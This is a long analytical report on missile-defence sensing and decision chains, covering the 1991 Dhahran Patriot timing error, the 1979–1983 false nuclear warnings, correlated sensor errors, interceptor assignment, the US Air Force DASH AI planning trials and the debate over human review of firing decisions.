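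Brief gaps are normal in a satellite network. The Space Development Agency (SDA) is building the Pentagon's low-orbit missile-tracking satellites. In The War Zone's *Link 16 coverage from space laser communications relays make major advances*, its then director, Derek Tournear, said that in early tests the laser links between satellites dropped about every other day and recovered in under 100 seconds. He considered that good enough for an operational system. In a full network the data could often take another route. If it could not, a tracker could fairly safely extrapolate the path of a ballistic warhead above the atmosphere, because that path is predictable. A hypersonic glider at 2 kilometres a second could fly up to 200 kilometres during such a gap and turn on the way.

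### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding Dhahran's air base did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to an error in how the battery's computer calculated time.

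Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed echoes only from the range gate, a region around that predicted point. An object inside the gate counted as a confirmed Scud.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was about a third of a second.

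| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the time error multiplied by about 2,000 metres a second. A Scud would be outside the gate after the battery had run for about 20 hours, and this battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

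If both times in the calculation had contained the same error, it would have cancelled when the computer subtracted one from the other. GAO does not explain why the error did not cancel, but presumably the computer converted some times more accurately than others.

The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February, the office in charge of Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. The shift grew steadily, so after 20 hours it would reach 50%, and the system would lose a Scud. Army officials did not calculate this because they assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for so long. The designers had expected Patriot to operate for only a few hours at each site.

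The Army released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later, it warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The Israelis discovered the problem because they had connected data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but did not use them, fearing they would cause a shutdown. Without such records the fault was hard to notice, because when a Scud was outside the gate, the software did not detect it again and treated the first detection as a false alarm. Correct timing would have given the battery a chance to fire, though it would not have guaranteed an intercept.

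### Larger and smaller models

A larger learned model may detect more targets but take longer. In the sea-clutter tests described earlier, the transformer took 0.39 seconds longer per radar map than cell averaging. If the rest of the chain took no time, this delay would add about 9 metres of error during a 5 g turn. If the rest took 1.8 seconds, it would add 43 metres. The added error is acceptable when the faster method would miss the target, but when both methods detect it, the faster one gives the better position during a turn. Some networks, such as Liu and Dai's learned tracker, avoid this trade-off by being both faster and more accurate.

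A model that processes images slightly more slowly than they arrive can fall further and further behind. In *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation*, the network took 0.21 seconds per image when it shared the drone's processor with the flight controller. If a camera supplied five images a second and the network processed every one, it would be 3 seconds behind after a minute and 30 seconds behind after ten. Software can skip images to keep up, but it may then miss an object that appears only briefly. The researchers ran several copies of the network in parallel. This produced more results per second, but the average delay increased because the copies competed for the same processor.

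They also found that the processor's speed was sensitive to the surrounding temperature, so they tested the drone with a delay of 0.4 seconds per image. Transmission brought the total to about 0.55 seconds, roughly twice the normal delay. The processor may therefore run slower in a hot aircraft than tests in a cool laboratory suggest.

Shrinking the image is one way to save time. *Input Resolution Matters* (2026) sets out tests of a small detector on images from 320 to 1,024 pixels wide, and the smallest have about a tenth as many pixels as the largest. But Dahlgren explains that the heat signature of a hypersonic weapon is usually smaller than one pixel of a satellite's image. Shrinking the image makes each pixel cover a larger area, which mixes the signature with more of the background, so the model could lose the target altogether.

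Language models are slower still. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) tested a system for satellites in which a language model calls a small image detector and writes up the result. On two fixed tasks, each run 20 times, the detector took milliseconds and the whole process took seconds. That may be fast enough to report on ships in a harbour, but not to update a missile's track several times a second. The paper makes no claim about accuracy, so it does not show whether the extra seconds improve the result.

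### Processing in orbit

Processing data on the satellite saves transmission time. Suppose a camera takes ten four-megapixel images a second, with 14 bits per pixel. Each image contains 56 million bits and would take 0.56 seconds to send over a link carrying 100 million bits a second, so the link would fall further behind with every image. A 500-bit detection report would take five millionths of a second.

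The Space Development Agency's satellites will work partly in this way. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) explains that a computer on each satellite will detect possible missiles and build two-dimensional tracks. Software on the ground will then fuse tracks from several satellites into three-dimensional ones. The agency plans to move that fusion into space later and to add automatic target recognition on board, according to its *Capability Roadmap* (2023). *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) lists faster responses and less dependence on a central ground site as the reasons for such a move, and the limited size, weight and power available for a satellite's computer as the obstacle.

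Radiation further limits the choice of computer, because charged particles can flip bits in memory. Dahlgren notes that radiation-hardened circuits are typically slower and more expensive than commercial ones. Some commercial operators are adopting ordinary processors anyway. *Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* reports that two of them have chosen Nvidia's Jetson Orin, the family of processors used in the drone tests. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) reports that finding objects in single images is becoming routine in orbit, but that complex comparison of images taken at different times remains largely unsolved. Missile tracking also depends on comparing images, but these are taken seconds apart rather than on different satellite passes.

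There is little military evidence so far. In the SDA's first test group, operators scheduled a satellite to record for ten minutes, and the raw data took several days to reach the ground. The group had only two ground stations and no working network between the satellites. A contractor told GAO that, to stay on schedule, it had launched the satellites without onboard processing software, and that the first satellite received the software in March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. By then, companies had ordered parts for the next two groups, so they could apply few of the lessons from the first. As of January 2026, GAO found that the SDA had not demonstrated timely and accurate tracks from either the satellites or the ground.

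Data from another programme has gone further along the chain. In a March 2025 exercise, the Missile Defense Agency processed satellite data through fire control and passed it to a ship, which simulated engaging a hypersonic target. According to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome 'affordability' hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, the Pentagon was seeking commercial sensors in February 2026 that were accurate and fast enough to guide interceptors. It wanted demonstrations in orbit 12 to 24 months after a contract.

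Even when on-board processing is fast, a satellite that sends only its detections gives software on the ground no way to search the original images for a missile it missed. The SDA's operational satellites will therefore send raw data too, but only when the links have spare capacity, which is least likely during a large attack.

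## How one error spreads, and why independent sensors matter

Each stage of the kill chain works on the output of the stage before it. If a sea spike passes the detection threshold, the tracker may build a false track from it, and the classifier then has to label an object that doesn't exist. Later stages often correct such errors, as when a tracker drops an isolated false detection. They tend to fail when the first error also alters the evidence they would need to catch it.

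### Cues that confirm themselves

A network saves time by pointing a second sensor where the first has reported something. The second sensor can use a lower threshold there, because it has fewer cells to test and so fewer chances of a false alarm. If the first report is vague, though, the second sensor may pick up noise and report it as confirmation.

Suppose a satellite's cue covers 1,000 radar cells, and the radar lowers its threshold from 4.75 to 3 standard deviations of the noise. The false-alarm probability per cell rises from one in a million to 0.00135. The chance that at least one of 1,000 empty cells exceeds the threshold is

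1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000 ≈ 0.74.

The radar would therefore "confirm" about three quarters of all false tracks. If there were a target with a signal of four standard deviations, the radar would report something 96% of the time. A report is thus only 0.96/0.74, or 1.3, times as likely for a real track as for a false one. If a track had a 10% chance of being real before the search, a report would raise that chance to only 13%. Software that treated the report as an ordinary detection at the normal threshold would put the chance at 96%.

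A precise cue works much better. If it covers only 20 cells, the radar confirms 2.7% of false tracks, and a confirmation raises the probability that the track is real from 10% to 78%.

The false detection also updates the track, which now appears to have support from two sensors, and the network may then send a third to look at the new position. Unlike in the double counting described earlier, the second sensor did make a new measurement, so labelling each measurement would not reveal the problem. The software also has to record that the detection followed a cue, what threshold the sensor used and how many cells it searched. It must record failed searches too, because if three sensors look and only one finds something, the other two results count against the track.

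### Updating one model changes the input of another

Suppose a detector finds 80 of every 100 missiles, and a classifier trained on its output labels 95% of those correctly, so together they identify 76. Engineers then retrain the detector, and it finds 90. But the extra ten are faint, and the new version also crops its radar images more tightly. The classifier, which the engineers left unchanged, was not trained on faint missiles or tight crops, so its accuracy falls to 80%. Together they now identify 72 missiles, four fewer than before the detector was retrained.

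A change in the detector's scores can do harm even if the detector still finds exactly the same objects. If the tracker confirms high-scoring detections sooner, as in the Australian sea-clutter experiment, a retrained detector that gives higher scores will also lead the tracker to confirm false tracks sooner.

Engineers can retrain the classifier on the new detector's output, but crews must then use the two versions together. If the new detector proves faulty and a crew goes back to the old one, the classifier again receives data it did not train on. Keeping versions matched will be hard in a network like Golden Dome, whose command software comes from nine companies with separate contracts. It will be even harder if crews retrain models within minutes, as the US Navy did with its sonobuoy model in 2026.

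### A sensor that drops out unnoticed

A fused track can continue after one of its sensors has failed. Some software repeats the sensor's last value, and some fills the gap with zeros or an average. Engineers may even have trained a fusion model on incomplete data so that it keeps working. The operator still sees one symbol per aircraft, but all the evidence for it now comes from one source. The missing IFF replies on USS Gettysburg were a loss of this kind.

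Suppose the network raises an alarm only if two independent sensors agree, and each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 cases. Both will give a false alarm together once in a million cases. If one sensor is down 1% of the time and the software treats missing data as agreement, the other sensor can raise an alarm alone during those outages, and false alarms become 11 times as common overall. If the software treats missing data as "no target" instead, it blocks every alarm during an outage, including real ones. The software needs a separate value for "no data", and someone has to decide in advance what the network does when a sensor is down.

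### The arithmetic of independence

The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying the two probabilities, which is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose something that happens once in 10,000 cases sets off both sensors at once. The rate of false agreement becomes

1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 101 in a million,

about 100 times what it was. The table also gives the share of agreed alarms that are right, if one object in 10,000 is hostile and each sensor detects 99% of hostile objects.

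| Sensors that must agree | False agreements per million cases | Agreed alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 1 | 99% |
| Two, with the shared cause | 101 | 49% |
| The same two, each with a tenth as many false alarms of its own | 100 | 49% |
| Three, all with the shared cause | 100 | 49% |
| Two with the shared cause, plus an independent third | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Improving the sensors hardly helps here, and neither does adding a third with the same weakness. The shared cause is easy to miss when sensors are tested separately, because it raises each one's false-alarm rate only from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000. To find it, engineers have to run both sensors on the same cases and count how often both are wrong. Even then, 10,000 cases without a target would produce only one shared false alarm on average, with a 37% chance of none.

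Shared software can make separate systems fail in the same way. The Patriot clock error of 1991 depended only on how long the computer had been running. Two batteries with the same software, switched on at the same time, would have shifted their range gates by the same amount, so the second would have been a poor backup for the first.

An outdated map could have a similar effect. An infrared satellite may detect a flare on a new gas platform, while a radar detects the platform's steel. If both use a map that shows open sea there, the two detections seem to support each other as signs of something suspicious.

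Shared flaws in training data can make two models miss the same target. If engineers labelled both sonar recordings and radar images using ships' broadcast positions, as the Canadian hydrophone study did with its recordings, both models would learn to ignore vessels that keep their transmitters off. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) lists mislabelled data and missing rare cases among the root causes of failure in learned systems. Either fault in a shared dataset would affect every model trained on it.

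### The early-warning rule

American missile warning has long relied on two physically different kinds of sensor, an approach Hart and Goldwater (1980) call "dual phenomenology" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate's armed services committee. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket's heat, but it does not produce a radar echo on a missile's path. A dead rocket body falling out of orbit produces a radar echo, but it has no burning motor for the satellites to detect.

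The second case occurred on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up such a body and reported a launch and a predicted impact. That year, duty officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America that sensors had detected. Only two led to a "threat assessment conference", the next level, which involved more senior people, and neither concerned a real attack.

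Agreement between the two kinds of sensor shows that there is a missile, but not where it will land. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise produced four real launches, and the computers projected that one of the missiles might reach the United States. This could have happened even with a satellite and a radar both working perfectly. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concludes that errors like this one could happen again, because no system can cover all exceptions.

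### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens showed a mass missile attack at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Staff had been testing NORAD's computers with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation had got into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

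A report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, attached to Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), explained how officers caught the error. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there had noticed contradictions. The screens showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars had detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either, which counted as evidence only because staff knew that the satellites and their data links were working.

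Brown wrote that a conference ruled the attack false in less than six minutes. By then NORAD had alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. But according to a later summary by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, the direct sensor data are the best evidence that the display was wrong.

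NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million. Before the move, test data entered the live system twice in March 1980. In one case a radar's computer classified a simulated target as real, and in the other an operator set a switch incorrectly, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Staff recognized both errors immediately.

The false warnings of May and June 1980 began in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. NORAD transmitted a message continuously so that the posts would notice if a line failed. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty circuit started replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

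Early on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards it showed 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines and telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, NORAD's screen received its data by a different route and never showed the false missiles. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

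Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts judged the data false within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers followed no logical sequence and differed from post to post. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off, and SAC kept its crews on alert for about half an hour.

NORAD then added a software check to catch the fault. The error recurred three days later, while technicians were trying to reproduce it. The check did not stop the false data, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It also gave the line-check message its own format and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. Before June, NORAD could not tell what those posts were receiving.

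SAC's instructions changed too. *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper for the Joint Chiefs, records that SAC would no longer alert its crews until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

In the main American cases, the fault was in the equipment behind the sensors, so a direct line to the sensors was enough to expose the error. On 26 September 1983, however, the error came from the sensor itself, a Soviet satellite system that reported several missiles launched from the United States. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the duty officer, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported this to the higher command centre. Podvig warns that there are almost no documents on Soviet incidents, and that most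 accounts come from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

The system first reported one launch and then four more. Petrov later said that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But missiles would have taken some minutes to rise into the radars' view, so at first the lack of radar detections was only weak evidence of a false alarm.

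A press account in the AI Incident Database traces the alarm to one satellite, Cosmos 1382, which had picked up sunlight reflected off cloud tops. If so, the four later reports added almost no evidence to the first, because the same sunlight could have produced all five. A program that treated the five reports as independent detections would have calculated a higher probability that the alarm was real after each one.

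Podvig's description of Soviet procedure makes it doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as many accounts claim. A warning could at most have led the leadership to open the channels for a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A missile defence can't wait for such confirmation, because its purpose is to prevent those explosions.

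### When learned models process both feeds

Sensors that measure different physical signals can still check each other when a learned model processes each feed. Sunlit cloud can fool an infrared model, but it produces no missile-like radar echo, so a radar model should usually reject it. This check is weaker if the two models share training data, a pretrained network, a map or a clock. By the arithmetic above, a shared cause behind fewer than a tenth of each sensor's false alarms is enough to remove most of the benefit of using two sensors.

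When a single network fuses the raw data, it produces one score, so there are no longer two separate results to compare. The network may also have learned to rely almost entirely on one sensor. Engineers can check for this by blanking each feed in turn and measuring how much the score changes.

The false data in 1980 was also erratic, which helped the officers recognize it. A modern crew might not get that clue, because tracking and fusion software produces smooth courses and steady labels even from bad input. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) adds that people cannot normally tell how an AI system reached its conclusion, and so cannot be certain that it is correct.

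The network also needs a rule for handling disagreement. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* that an AI system may choose the wrong action when another AI or decision aid disagrees with it. In 1980, officers settled the disagreement by telephone. Afterwards, the Pentagon kept a secure line permanently open between the command centres, as Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident*.

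The two-sensor rule can therefore still work with learned models if engineers keep the processing independent as well as the sensors. They could train the two models on separately collected and labelled data, or use a learned model on one feed and a conventional detector and tracker on the other. Command posts could also keep a direct feed from each sensor that bypasses the fusion software, as SAC had from the satellites. All of this costs money, and the models would probably be less accurate because each would train on less data.

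### When only one sensor can detect the target in time

Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more real targets. If each sensor detects 90% of missiles and their misses are independent, both detect 81%. In an attack by 200 missiles, 38 would lack confirmation. If one sensor were enough, the defence would miss only two. But it would also act on about 2,000 false alarms per million cases, compared with one per million if both sensors had to agree.

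Waiting can do even more harm. If an airborne radar picks up the cruise missile of the opening example 400 kilometres out and the network waits for a ship's radar to confirm it, the defence loses nearly 24 minutes and has three left. A ground radar may not detect a rocket in time for an interceptor meant to hit it while its engine is still burning. A second infrared satellite would help somewhat, because sunlight that a cloud reflects towards one satellite will usually miss another at a different angle. But two satellites of the same type may still share software and training data.

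Even an early-warning system with two kinds of sensor can leave very little time. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) reports that, after a false warning of a submarine launch in October 1979, the White House aide William Odom wrote that the phone call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

One compromise is to let a single sensor trigger only steps that commanders can reverse. The bomber alerts of June 1980 worked this way, and Hart and Goldwater thought them prudent because the aircraft needed every minute to escape a real attack. A missile defence could similarly turn other sensors towards the target and ready an interceptor while waiting for a second source. But repeated false alerts also carry risks. Brown told Carter he was determined that false alerts should not cause a real alarm "to be ignored", and Hart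 and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were still tracing the false one.

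## Choosing an interceptor and deciding to fire

Commanders can reverse most of the steps before a launch, but not the launch itself. Before launch, the network has to assign interceptors to targets, and a person or an automated system has to decide whether the evidence about each target justifies a shot.

### Matching interceptors to targets

Suppose three missiles are approaching and the defence has five interceptors, each with a 70% chance of destroying its target. Missile A is heading for a city, B for an air base and C for a warehouse, and planners value the damage they would do at 10, 4 and 1. If the shots are independent, a missile worth *v* with *n* interceptors sent against it causes an expected damage of

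*v* × 0.3ⁿ.

The software looks for the split of the five interceptors that minimizes total expected damage. The first interceptor sent at A reduces it by 7 units and the second by 2.1. For B the reductions are 2.8 and 0.84, and for C the first interceptor gives a reduction of 0.7. Choosing the largest remaining reduction each time assigns two interceptors to A, two to B and one to C, which leaves an expected damage of 1.56.

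Suppose clutter creates a fourth track, D, that also seems to be heading for the city. If the software treats D as real, it sends two interceptors at A, two at D, one at B and none at C. The expected damage from the real missiles doubles to 3.1.

The software can reduce this waste by multiplying each track's value by the probability that the object exists. If D has a 5% chance of being real, its value drops to 0.5, and an interceptor sent at it would save only 0.35. D then gets no interceptors, and the other tracks keep the original five. This works only if the tracker's probability is about right. The tracker might assign a probability close to one to a false track that a second sensor has "confirmed" after a vague cue.

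Taking the largest saving each time gives the best answer when all the interceptors are equally good against every target, but it can fail when they differ. Suppose two launchers have one interceptor each. The first has a 90% chance of destroying missile A and an 80% chance of destroying missile B, while the second has an 80% chance against A and 10% against B. The simple rule assigns the first launcher to A because 90% is the highest chance, leaving B to the second. That destroys 1.0 missiles on average, whereas swapping the targets destroys 1.6.

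With 20 interceptors at different sites and ten targets, there are 10²⁰ possible assignments. Engineers call choosing the best one the weapon-target assignment problem. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Practical software therefore computes a good assignment rather than the best one. The simple rule always achieves at least half of the largest possible saving.

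If there is time, the defence can save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. Firing up to two interceptors this way destroys the target 91% of the time, the same as firing two together, but uses only 1.3 interceptors on average. A false track can defeat this method too. The first interceptor finds nothing, the network records a miss, and the software proposes another shot. To avoid this, the software has to treat an interceptor that finds nothing as evidence that the track is false.

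Interceptors in orbit would make the problem harder. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that one can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit brings it within range. The possible pairings of interceptors and missiles would therefore change from second to second.

### The US Air Force's DASH trials

Some of the most detailed public evidence on AI tools for this kind of matching comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Its problems involved planning strikes and other operations over minutes, a slower pace than missile defence.

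At DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the trials, said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced 400 times as many plans per second. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Col. John Ohlund, the team's director, described recommendations as "16-fold faster", but it is unclear what he was comparing.

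The accounts also differ on accuracy. Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Both statements could be true if people's plans were wrong about as often, but the release gives no score for people. Its only validity figures are for one algorithm, whose recommendations would have improved from 70% valid to more than 90% with a single adjustment. The wording suggests that the team worked this out afterwards without rerunning the trial.

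The number of plans also makes them hard to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. An officer who spent ten seconds on each plan would need 50 minutes to check all 300, and errors as subtle as the one Claude described could take longer to spot.

DASH-3, in September 2025, covered a wider range of problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. The official release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), reports that 97% of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those made by American, Canadian and British personnel. The software took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people.

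The Air Force does not say in these accounts who judged the plans or what made one viable. Ohlund said the tools considered risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, so a viable plan presumably had to be workable in those respects. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. DASH-3 may therefore not have tested for the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH-2.

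The comparison also favoured the software in some ways. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour for each set of problems. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the 97% result had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form its software could use. The Air Force did not publish the other companies' scores. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

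DASH-3 is still good evidence that software can beat people at a planning task with many unfamiliar facts and little time. It is much weaker evidence about the decision to fire, because the published accounts do not mention false tracks, friendly aircraft labeled as hostile or out-of-date positions among the inputs. Given a false track, a tool could choose the ideal weapon for a target that does not exist.

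The Air Force ran more trials in 2026. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that an experiment called MASH combined tools from earlier sprints to work on problems across air, space, sea, land and cyberspace. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes faster decisions and better teamwork between people and software. In September the service reported on another DASH trial, in which a Space Force officer led a joint crew. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers measured the crew's workload and that a government-owned program let competing companies' tools run side by side. The reported findings mostly concern speed, workload and integration, so they add little to what DASH-3 showed about errors.

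### The firing threshold

Even a good assignment leaves open whether to shoot. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a threat, *L*_false the loss from shooting down something harmless, and *L*_miss the loss from letting a threat through. Assume for now that interceptors always hit and cost nothing. Firing then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*_false, and holding fire has an expected loss of *p* × *L*_miss. Firing is better when

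*p* × *L*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *L*_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > *L*_false / (*L*_false + *L*_miss).

The table applies this rule to three invented cases, with losses measured only in lives.

| Situation | *L*_false | *L*_miss | Fire above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime: may be an airliner, or a missile aimed at a small base | 200 | 20 | 91% |
| Attack, civil flights grounded: may be a friendly two-seat jet, or the same missile | 2 | 20 | 9% |
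| Peacetime: may be an airliner, or a missile with a nuclear warhead | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |

Under the second row, a crew could fire at a jet that is 90% likely to be friendly. Few commanders would accept that, which suggests that they consider more than the lives lost when they weigh shooting down their own aircraft. The calculation is still useful because it requires planners to state how they value each mistake before an attack begins.

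The third row shows how strongly the decision to fire depends on the estimate of how common threats are. With the earlier classifier and one hostile track in 10,000, about 1% of alarms are right. That is above the 0.2% threshold, so following the rule would mean firing at about 450 American flights a day. This absurd result comes from assuming that one flight in 10,000 is a nuclear missile. If the true share were one in a billion, the same alarm would have a one in ten million chance of being right, far below the threshold.

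The losses and the share of hostile tracks usually shift together when an attack begins. To justify firing, the evidence must be more likely to come from a threat than from a harmless object by a factor of at least

(*L*_false / *L*_miss) × (harmless tracks / hostile tracks).

In the first row, with one hostile track in 10,000, that factor is 10 × 9,999, or about 100,000. In the second row, with equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, it is 0.1, so the required strength of evidence is a million times lower.

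Scarce interceptors push the threshold back up. If an interceptor hits with probability *h* and would save *c* lives if the defence kept it for later, the threshold becomes

(*L*_false + *c*/*h*) / (*L*_false + *L*_miss).

Setting *h* to 0.7 and *c* to 7 raises the second row's threshold from 9% to 55%. A defence that expects a long attack should therefore require better evidence than one facing a single wave.

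The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the probability of a threat in the first row is 95%. The expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10 lives from firing and 0.95 × 20 = 19 from holding fire, so under the rule the system should fire. But suppose ten more seconds would be enough to identify the object, with a 5% chance that the delay lets a real missile through. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.95 × 0.05 × 20, or about one life. Software that checks only whether a track has crossed the threshold would fire too early here.

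### The argument over human review

Guetlein plans to automate more of Golden Dome as an attack speeds up. In peacetime, he says, command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop". The case for automating more during an attack rests largely on time. If 100 tracks arrive in five minutes, one operator has 3 seconds per track. Ten operators would have 30 seconds per track if they could divide the work perfectly.

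Supporters of automation also want smaller crews. Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, quoted in Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), proposed moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control, with software recommending intercepts, which he thought could cut the people needed from a dozen to two. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, calls the person at the decision step "the limitation" and argues that an opponent who removes that step will act orders of magnitude faster. It also questions whether some reviewers still do anything useful. But its detailed case is about cyber operations, and it concedes that lethal decisions are harder.

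Claude drew a different lesson from DASH-2. He expects a great deal of automation, but still wants a person to decide at some point that the action is right. The US Army's plans for Golden Dome lie between these positions. Maj. Gen. Frank Lozano told Defense News that the Army would first list what operators do at each terminal and what data they use, then write software to make the same decisions. The software would have to detect when it lacked the authority to make a decision and return that decision to a person.

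Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that people will have no time to decide on each shot by an orbiting interceptor. They object that Guetlein's description leaves out who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the software may then take alone, and what happens if an opponent learns what triggers the change. They want officials to write these rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel's Home Front Command did for the sirens that sound automatically after a radar detection. The formula above allows a much lower threshold for a siren than for an interceptor, however, because a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes, while a false interception might destroy an airliner.

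Planners can give people more time by sending them only the doubtful tracks. If software settles 90 of the 100, one operator has 30 seconds for each of the other ten. But then nobody reviews wrong labels that have high scores, and earlier experiments showed that learned models make many such mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. Operators could also approve tracks in groups. Five groups of 20 would allow a minute per group, but an operator who approved a group of missiles would also approve any airliner the software had wrongly included.

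Human approval is easiest to justify in peacetime, when there are few suspicious tracks and nearly all of them are harmless. In a mass attack, three seconds per track gives an operator time to do little more than agree with the software. Guetlein's general approach therefore makes sense, but switching from human approval to automatic fire is dangerous. Flight 752 took off from an open airport while air defence crews were expecting an attack. If a crew had already switched to automatic fire at such a moment, the system would have been using a wartime threshold while civil aircraft were still flying.

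### What the Patriot shootdowns show about review

Two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how a person can approve a wrong decision. In March, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification rules were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, including types Iraq was not known to have. The battery's crew sent the jet an IFF query and got no answer.

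The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. It also concluded that the software would probably have changed the label if they had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. In a case like this, waiting is better than firing, even though the track has met the written criteria.

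On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile. In his book *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes how a battalion officer ordered the launchers made ready without having decided to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. By this account, the officer misunderstood what the order would do, and more time to study the track might not have helped.

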